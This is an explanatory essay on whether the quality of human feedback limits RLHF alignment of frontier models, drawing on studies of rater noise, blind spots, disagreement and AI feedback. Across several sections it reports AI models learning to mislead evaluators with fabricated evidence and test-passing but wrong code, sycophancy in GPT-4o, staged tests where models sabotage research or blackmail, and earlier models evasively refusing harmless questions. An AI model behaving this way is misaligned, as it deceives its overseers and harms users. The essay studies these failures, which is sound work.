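# Is the quality of human feedback the binding constraint on aligning frontier models?

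## What it would mean for human feedback to be the binding constraint

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but does not make it answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further to behave as they and its users intend, a goal called alignment. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model trains to score well on the predictions.

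The raters who supply the judgements often work fast, may know little about the subject, and do not always agree. Some researchers therefore suspect that the quality of these judgements is the main obstacle to aligning frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* that alignment research concentrates on algorithms and underestimates the importance of data. Whether they are right depends on what would happen if the judgements got better and nothing else changed.

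### How RLHF turns judgements into behaviour

Suppose a user asks, "Why is it hotter in summer than in winter?" and the model produces two answers. Answer A is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer the sunlight is more direct and the days are longer. Answer B is that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Answer B is a common misconception. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

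In the first step, a rater reads both answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons, over many prompts.

In the second step, they fit the reward model, r, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual way to connect these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

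Here P is the probability that a rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the best fit puts A's score about 1 above B's, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

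In the third step, the original model trains to earn high scores from r without straying too far from where it began. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise in a form equivalent to this one:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The model being trained, called the policy, is π, and π₀ is the same model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier.

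Suppose the model can give only answers A and B, and begins by giving each half the time. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of A by e raised to the power (r(A) − r(B))/λ. With a gap of 1 and λ = 0.5, the model ends up giving answer A about 88% of the time. Now suppose that 70 raters in 100 share the misconception and pick B. The fitted gap is then about 0.85 in B's favour, and the same training produces a model that gives the wrong answer 84% of the time. The second and third steps both worked correctly, but the optimisation was applied to a bad signal and made the error more common among the model's answers than it was among the raters.

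The procedure therefore assumes that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists both among several strong assumptions. The claim that human feedback is the binding constraint concerns the first assumption.

### A test for the claim

In economics and optimisation, a constraint binds when loosening it, with everything else fixed, would improve the result. A factory with idle machines and too few workers would produce more with another worker but not with another machine. Several constraints can bind at once, and which ones bind can change. If the factory hires enough workers, it will run short of machines.

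For RLHF, an experiment could apply this definition by training the same starting model twice, with the same prompts, number of judgements and training recipe, but better judgements the second time. If the second trained model behaves better, feedback was a binding constraint in that setting. If it still has certain failures, something else is responsible for those. Showing that feedback is *the* binding constraint would also require showing that better feedback helps more than an equally feasible improvement elsewhere.

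An experiment meant to test the quality of feedback can easily change its quantity or source too. Quality is how reliably each judgement favours the answer that better serves the intended goal, quantity is the number of judgements, and source is who or what makes them. A developer who replaces crowd workers with doctors changes the source, probably raises the quality, and on a fixed budget reduces the quantity. Replacing people with a model that judges by written principles (AI feedback) changes the source and usually increases the quantity, because such judgements are cheap.

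Human feedback can be poor in different ways, which need different remedies. A careless error is a slip that varies from case to case, as when a tired rater who knows about the Earth's tilt clicks on B. If raters slip one time in ten and otherwise pick A, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, in A's favour. As long as raters slip less than half the time, a developer can make up for carelessness by collecting enough judgements to rank the answers correctly.

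A blind spot is an error that raters share and repeat, like the belief that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. Ten thousand more raters with the same belief would only make the reward model's preference for B more precise. Disagreement is different because neither rater is mistaken. One may want a single sentence fit for a child, while another wants the geometry. A single score cannot record both preferences, so it ends up near whichever is more common. Outsiders can't easily tell how much disagreement goes into training, because most major RLHF papers do not report how often their raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

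The experiment also needs a measure of "behaves better". The obvious one is to ask raters which of the two trained models they prefer, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this evaluation uses the same signal as the training, human approval, so their failures will be correlated. Raters who chose answer B will also approve of the model that learned to give it. More informative measures don't rely on those raters' approval. They include questions with known answers, code that either runs or crashes, review by experts with plenty of time, and situations arranged to look unsupervised. None of them captures all of alignment, since a model can, for example, do well on factual questions and still flatter its users.

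Reward-model accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward, is also an inadequate measure. In practice developers estimate it from pairs that people or models have labelled, so a reward model can score well by reproducing blind spots in the labels. Razin and colleagues prove that even accuracy against the true reward is not enough for effective training. For example, a reward model might rank three answers correctly by giving answer A 0.51, answer B 0.50 and gibberish −1. But the language model hardly ever writes gibberish, and the answers it does write get almost the same score, which leaves little signal for training. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores over the answers that the starting model is likely to give. If V falls by a factor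 of a thousand, this lower bound rises tenfold. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the true reward if the learned model separated the likely answers more widely.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, offers similar evidence. It trained one language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality, and some top scorers did badly because they were not built on the same base model as the language model being trained. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but does not guarantee it. The tasks mostly measured skill, so the result concerns the mechanics of training more than honesty or safety. Still, a study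 that improves the labels and reports only a more accurate reward model has not shown that alignment improved.

### Where a well-known survey places the problems

Advocates of the bottleneck claim often cite the survey by Casper and colleagues. It dates from 2023, when GPT-4 and Llama 2 were the current models, and its 32 authors reviewed more than 250 papers. They sort the problems of RLHF by the part of the procedure in which each arises, and label each problem "tractable" or "fundamental". A fundamental problem is one that better practice may ease but that RLHF cannot fully solve, so that developers must either use another method or compensate with other safeguards. The headings give this count:

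| Part of the procedure | Problems | Of which fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10 | 4 |
| Reward model | 5 | 4 |
| Policy | 6 | 2 |
| Training reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 10 |

The four fundamental problems with feedback are that people cannot judge hard tasks well, models can mislead them, good feedback costs more, and richer forms of feedback take more effort. A less obvious part of the last problem is that simple comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a rater always values one kind of answer at 1. The rater values another kind at 10 when they recognise its worth, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The second kind averages 4 by the rater's own valuation, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to comparisons will rank it lower.

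The survey lists four problems with the reward model. One person's values are difficult to express as a function, a single function cannot represent a diverse society, and a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels. The fourth is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The two fundamental problems with the policy are that it can fail in deployment even if every reward in training was correct, and that optimal agents tend to seek power.

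By this count, six of the ten fundamental problems lie outside feedback, which undercuts advocates who cite the survey. But the count is not strong evidence against them either. Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental "soft", and in an appendix they describe three of the ten labels as marginal: those for one person's values, for the reward model's generalisation and for the policy's failures in deployment. All three lie outside feedback, so without them feedback accounts for four of the remaining seven. The borders between the parts are also debatable, since the problem of a diverse society is basically a problem of disagreement among raters. However the problems are counted, some failures would occur even with correct judgements, which is evidence against the claim that feedback is the only limit.

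The survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 and as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. One reader of the LessWrong forum post announcing it, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, welcomed the survey as probably the best resource on a subject that had mostly received short, informal treatment. Another found several key citations missing. A third doubted that the authors' case for transparency was specific to RLHF, and they conceded that transparency's core advantages were not. The post also contained a sharper complaint than any about raters, that RLHF seemed to have undergone "capabilities capture", meaning it had done more to make models capable than to make them safe.

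In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Casper (2023) reported becoming less sure, as the work went on, that the use of RLHF in deployed models was a sign of a healthy, safety-minded field. Developers' own safety evaluations had missed many of the models' failures. An update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describes RLHF as well established but notes that human feedback can be "inconsistent, systematically flawed, or incomplete". It also reports work during 2025 on detecting misleading patterns in feedback and on tools that help evaluators find errors. The update is compatible with feedback being one important limit, but does not rank it above the others.

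### Alignment as a data-quality problem

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton (2022) argues more directly for putting feedback first. He proposes treating outer alignment, the question of whether the training signal favours the right behaviour, as a matter of data quality. Under this proposal, outer alignment is solved if the training data correctly favour aligned over unaligned behaviour, but not if errors in the data cause an unaligned policy to score higher.

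Researchers worry most about errors that arise because a task is too hard for people to evaluate. Hilton sees good reason for this, since such errors reward a model for deceiving its evaluators and get worse as models become more capable. But Hilton thinks mundane errors could also be catastrophic, because even a method that is perfect on paper would fail if people carried it out badly. The right defence depends on how much data alignment needs. Developers can scrutinise every item if they need only a little, but if they need a great deal, they must delegate the work, check it and guard against saboteurs.

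Hilton leaves open how much data is needed. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a model capable enough to understand the instruction "be intent aligned" might need very little data to adopt that aim. But each judgement provides little information when used as a reward, and a model that knows exactly how people evaluate it may be better able to exploit them.

One commenter on the post objected to treating outer alignment as a data-quality problem. Perfect labels might produce an aligned model in principle, but so would the right cosmic rays striking a processor, and nobody can get perfect labels. The commenter argued that a real solution has to work with data of the quality and quantity that developers can obtain. It must also build in good generalisation from the start, because a developer cannot "bolt generalization capabilities" onto a system afterwards.

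Hilton answered that the equivalence holds by definition for a general-purpose objective such as reinforcement learning. Outer alignment then means that some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy, which depends on the data. Hilton added that serious proposals for supervising stronger models, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, use general-purpose objectives and would fail in practice without good data. Hilton conceded that data quality does not guarantee robust generalisation, but regarded that as a separate matter. The commenter was not persuaded, and held that researchers should choose the data and the architecture together, guided by a theory of how the model will learn what they want.

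Hilton's equivalence is sound as a definition, but it doesn't settle how good "high enough" quality has to be or whether people can supply it. The objection about generalisation is more fundamental. Another commenter observed that many policies, some good and some bad, can fit the same data equally well. A model that behaved well on every training prompt and badly elsewhere would earn the same reward in training as one that behaved well everywhere, however good the judgements on those prompts were. The bottleneck claim therefore needs evidence both that raters make mistakes and that a model trained on better judgements would also behave better on prompts that nobody judged.

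## Mistakes, blind spots and disagreement among human raters

Suppose that five raters judge the same pair of answers independently, and that each is wrong 25% of the time. Their majority is wrong only when at least three of them slip on the same pair. The probability of this is

10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10

If 25 raters are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If they instead share a mistaken belief that makes them all wrong on the same 25% of pairs, the majority is wrong 25% of the time, however many raters there are. Individual error rates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

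### Careless error

Developers seldom pay five people to judge every pair, but training a reward model also averages out some mistakes. The model fits a single function to many thousands of comparisons, so correct judgements on similar pairs can outweigh a mistake on one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested how well this works when raters are careless. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people marked their preference between two answers on a seven-step scale. They replaced some of the labels with random ones, then trained reward models on the altered data. The models' accuracy on two benchmarks was as follows.

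| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance matches the clean baseline when 25% of the labels are replaced with random ones. This is true on RM-Bench, but the score on RewardBench fell by four points. Replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences, because a random label points the wrong way three times in seven. The noise affected hard judgements most. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell from 80% to 62% on RewardBench's reasoning questions but by only two points on its safety questions.

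In another condition, the researchers moved every label one step up or down the scale, and the RewardBench score stayed at about 84%. They call this "systematic" noise, but the direction was random for each label, and a single step cannot turn a preference for one answer into a preference for the other, so the result is not evidence about blind spots. The experiment also used only the researchers' own training method and measured only the reward model. Still, the results fit the arithmetic above. Careless errors do some harm, especially on hard questions, but the signal remains even with a good many of them.

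Nobody knows exactly how much noise real datasets contain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error-finding tool over five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one, 39% in the widely used HH-RLHF dataset and 48% in another. These figures are not measured error rates, because a tool that looks for labels out of line with the rest of the data will tend to flag labels from raters with unusual values and miss mistakes that every rater makes.

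### Blind spots

Blind spots matter more in training than their frequency among raters suggests, because the model can learn to produce whatever fools people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. One model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another of the same size wrote Python programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

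The researchers ran RLHF on the reading model twice from the same starting point, using a different reward model each time. The first reward model was trained on judgements from people who had assessed similar arguments with no time limit. The second was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For code, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. Raters in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule's results correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

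In all three cases, raters approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely changed. In the table, "false approvals" means the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges with no time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
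| Code, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped. On code, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Instead, the outputs had changed. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, whereas the trained model argued consistently for its wrong answer and supported it with invented or selectively quoted evidence. The trained code model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but the raters caught the error in the original model's program and missed those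 in the trained model's.

Rushed labeling of the training data can't fully explain the rise in false approvals, since they rose just as much when the labelers had unlimited time. The final raters may still have missed so much because they were rushed.

Wen and colleagues also ran something close to a test of whether feedback is a binding constraint. They trained the same starting models on the true reward, which depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than before, so a better signal did produce a better model in this setting. But the true reward removed both the raters' mistakes and the reward model's errors in imitating their judgements, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing each.

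The study has other limits. The models were small even for 2024, the reward for code was simulated, and raters gave only a right-or-wrong verdict and a confidence level. The paper's summary of its training data also lists only the question and answer options as the reading model's input, not the passage. If the model trained without the passage, it had much more room to improve its arguments than its answers, and the result would exaggerate what happens when a model can do the task.

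OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, led to a related failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

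The only warning before the release came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. The episode partly supports the claim that feedback quality is the bottleneck, because ordinary users shared a blind spot that adding more of them would not have removed. But OpenAI already had better judgements, both in its main reward signal and from its testers, and gave them too little weight. Since it changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the users' ratings.

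Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a much more sweeping argument about rater error in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky holds that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model that predicts human ratings as well as possible must therefore predict the errors too, including the high scores people give when something fools them, so better learning does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky concludes that the result would be fatal if a powerful system found the outcomes with the highest possible ratings.

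In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the LessWrong forum, one participant accepts that the errors are systematic but asks why they should be lethal. The participant argues that a reward model slightly wrong in a predictable direction would lose some value where it is wrong. RLHF also rewards a lot of good behaviour, which should count against any plan to seize control and fake the results. The other participant replies that a slightly wrong reward model would be fine if it were slightly wrong everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and strong optimisation will find those situations. Even everyday ratings can mislead. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of the memory.

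The first participant also wonders whether developers could avoid training deception by having people rate a fixed set of outcomes, so that the model cannot practise deceiving them, but then recognises that the model can exploit the reward model instead. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, judges had rated a fixed collection of arguments, and the trained model still became better at misleading other people. This supports both the participant's point and the first half of Yudkowsky's argument, that models learn raters' errors. No experiment on 7-billion-parameter models can settle whether the errors would be fatal under much stronger optimisation, which depends on how reward models behave far outside their training data.

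### Better labels or more labels

If blind spots do the most damage, improving human judgements should help more than collecting more of the same kind. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early hint of this by showing that 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers could turn a large pretrained model into a capable assistant without RLHF. But the model was trained to imitate those examples, so the result is not direct evidence about human judgements of a model's own answers.

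For judgements, the usual starting point is a study of overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, its gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, because the model was now exploiting errors in the learned reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data to this law:

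gain in gold reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons, and K is the divergence from the starting model that training allows. The smaller of log M and K is the binding constraint. If K is smaller, further training helps but more comparisons do not. If log M is smaller, only more comparisons help, and the gain grows slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

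The reason is that training resembles choosing the best of many candidates whose quality follows a bell curve. More comparisons let the developer choose from more candidates, but the best of a million is only modestly better than the best of a thousand. To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit when they added random noise to the comparisons. However, all the labels came from the gold-standard model, so the simulated raters had no blind spots, and even under those favourable conditions extra data improved the results slowly.

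In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared data quantity with data quality more directly while building a set of reward models. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data did not improve the models, whereas adding checked pairs did. This is weaker evidence about human raters than it seems, because the researchers had used the human-labelled pairs in an earlier stage and drew the unchecked pairs from the remainder.

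Their experiment on working conditions is more informative. The same annotators checked three similar batches of pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers trained a reward model on each batch. The first model's average benchmark score was 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and a guideline for judging the pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
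| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 may be chance, since reward models trained on the three batches before any checking already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 is harder to attribute to chance, and it came from the same people. In a separate comparison, checking by AI models alone added only 0.1 points. Much of the apparent limit on human judgement may therefore come from the time, information and tools that raters get. However, these figures are all based on reward-model scores, which don't measure how a language model behaves after training.

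### Disagreement

Casper and colleagues report that in several early RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If all raters wanted the same thing and made mistakes independently, these figures would imply that each was wrong between 13% and 25% of the time. But the same figures would result if nobody made mistakes and the same proportion of raters preferred the other answer. A blind spot shared by raters would raise agreement. The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of quality, and finding out why raters differ requires other evidence.

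In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health prompts on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and hallucinations, and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

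Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed cultural context and gave good marks for "boundaries" only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on that criterion. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third almost always gave a 2, so an average of 3 would represent neither view.

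The study has only three raters, and its statistics probably overstate the problem for RLHF. They count a rater who is uniformly stricter than another as disagreeing, but the two may still prefer the same one of two answers. The interviews are more important because they show that highly qualified people who understood the task disagreed about what a good answer was, so replacing them with even better psychiatrists would not remove the disagreement.

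Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect a range of values, conclude that disagreement among raters is information. They propose reward models that predict a spread of opinions or adapt to individual users, instead of producing a single score. OpenAI conceded part of their case after the GPT-4o episode, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

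Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check that raters have preferences before asking how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that others make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One rater in a public dataset gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to three identical exchanges in which a user said "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another rater, scoring harmfulness, gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that meant much the same.

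Such cases were not confined to a few bad raters. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given very different scores to exactly the same exchange. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

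The less consistent half of raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the flips don't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may partly select for severity. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

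The pluralist view and this objection can both be right about different ratings. The psychiatrists could explain their standards and applied them consistently, so averaging their scores loses information. The rater who gave "Hello" three different scores had no standard to preserve, so a reward model built to represent that person's values would be modelling noise. Developers can partly distinguish the two cases by showing raters the same item twice, rewording it, and letting them answer that they have no preference. But a consistent rater can still misunderstand the criterion, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

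Better feedback could remove much of the apparent disagreement among raters, including disagreement caused by slips, misread instructions and answers given without an opinion. It could also reduce the blind spots that come from lack of time, knowledge or tools. Conflicts between considered standards would remain, and better raters might even make them clearer. More accurate rating can't resolve these conflicts, so the developer has to decide whose standard the model should follow, or when it should follow different standards for different users.

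## Replacing or assisting the human rater

Once a developer has decided what standard a model should follow, it can write the standard down and have another model apply it. With this AI feedback, the developer can change the standard without paying people to label everything again. But the judging model learned from people's writing, and often from their ratings too, so it may share their blind spots.

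### Judging by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed the best-known version of this approach in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model trained by RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against hacking. They ran this process of critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time with a principle picked at random from a written list of 16. Then they trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

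The next stage was RLHF with a model judging some of the answers. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. Another model read the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and chose the answer that better fit the principle. The researchers recorded the probability the judging model gave each answer, so a close call counted for less than a clear one. They added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on all the comparisons and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

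Anthropic tried this partly because its earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and models trained on their judgements often refused to discuss controversial questions. It also wanted people to be able to see what a model was being taught, which they can do by reading 16 principles but not by reading tens of thousands of labels. Finally, it wanted a way to supervise models on tasks where they match or surpass people.

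Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained objection to an evasion, and hadn't told the people who supplied the earlier labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. Because the AI judges had better instructions than the human labelers, the experiment can't show which would judge better on equal terms. Too much training on the AI's judgments also made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances, such as telling a user who had asked about white superiority that they were valued exactly as they were. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

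Constitutional AI uses written principles to shape the training data but does not train the final model on the text of those principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of its safety policies. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. Finally, OpenAI uses the same reward model for reinforcement learning. People write the policies but do not have to label the answers. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 also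 reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Anthropic has since moved from principles towards explanations. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* announced a long document explaining why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can use both to train later models. In the document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why they distrust bare rules. A model trained to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

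Some experiments support the emphasis on reasons. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* used staged situations where a model could, for example, sabotage research or blackmail someone. Training on examples in which the model behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote those examples to include the model's reasoning about its values, misconduct fell to 3%. Both sets of examples favoured the same actions, so the improvement came from the added reasoning, which a verdict alone leaves out.

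*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before their alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had covered. This is evidence that feedback is not the only limit on alignment.

AI judges have not fully replaced people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on about 3 million human preference judgements. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind still trains AI raters with human input and uses human judgements for evaluation.

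| Developer and date | Source of judgements |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Constitutional AI (2022) | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | People |
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | For safety, a reward model with access to written policies |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | For alignment, mostly RLHF on chat conversations |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | People, and AI raters trained with human input |
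| Anthropic, Claude (2026) | Among other sources, Claude's own rankings based on the constitution |

### Labels without raters

Jiaxin Wen, who led the study of misled raters, also led the work on unsupervised elicitation, which goes further than AI feedback by using no human labels at all. It assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that training only needs to draw them out. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

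score = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express one concept. The constant α sets the sum's weight. Without the second term, the method could make the labels perfectly predictable by labeling every statement "true".

Suppose there are four statements to label: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse can't both be labelled true, but the labels could favour both honesty and cheating without contradiction. Those labels would score poorly because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless will predict the same label for correct code.

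Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early in the search, some that lower it, so that it can escape a bad start.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on its own labels, reached 90.9% accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% when trained on the true labels, so the method had not simply reproduced popular errors. On Alpaca, a dataset where the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the method scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. But each human training label in Alpaca came from one person, while each test label was the majority verdict of four, so the method may have won by avoiding individual raters' careless errors.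 The test labels would still contain any blind spot the raters shared.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

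These scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, not from people or tests with known answers. If that reward model shared a blind spot with either assistant, the scores would not reflect it. People also wrote the description of the task, which was to decide whether one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other.

A deliberately unfair test shows why people have to state their preferences. The researchers invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to this preference, so consistent labels did not help.

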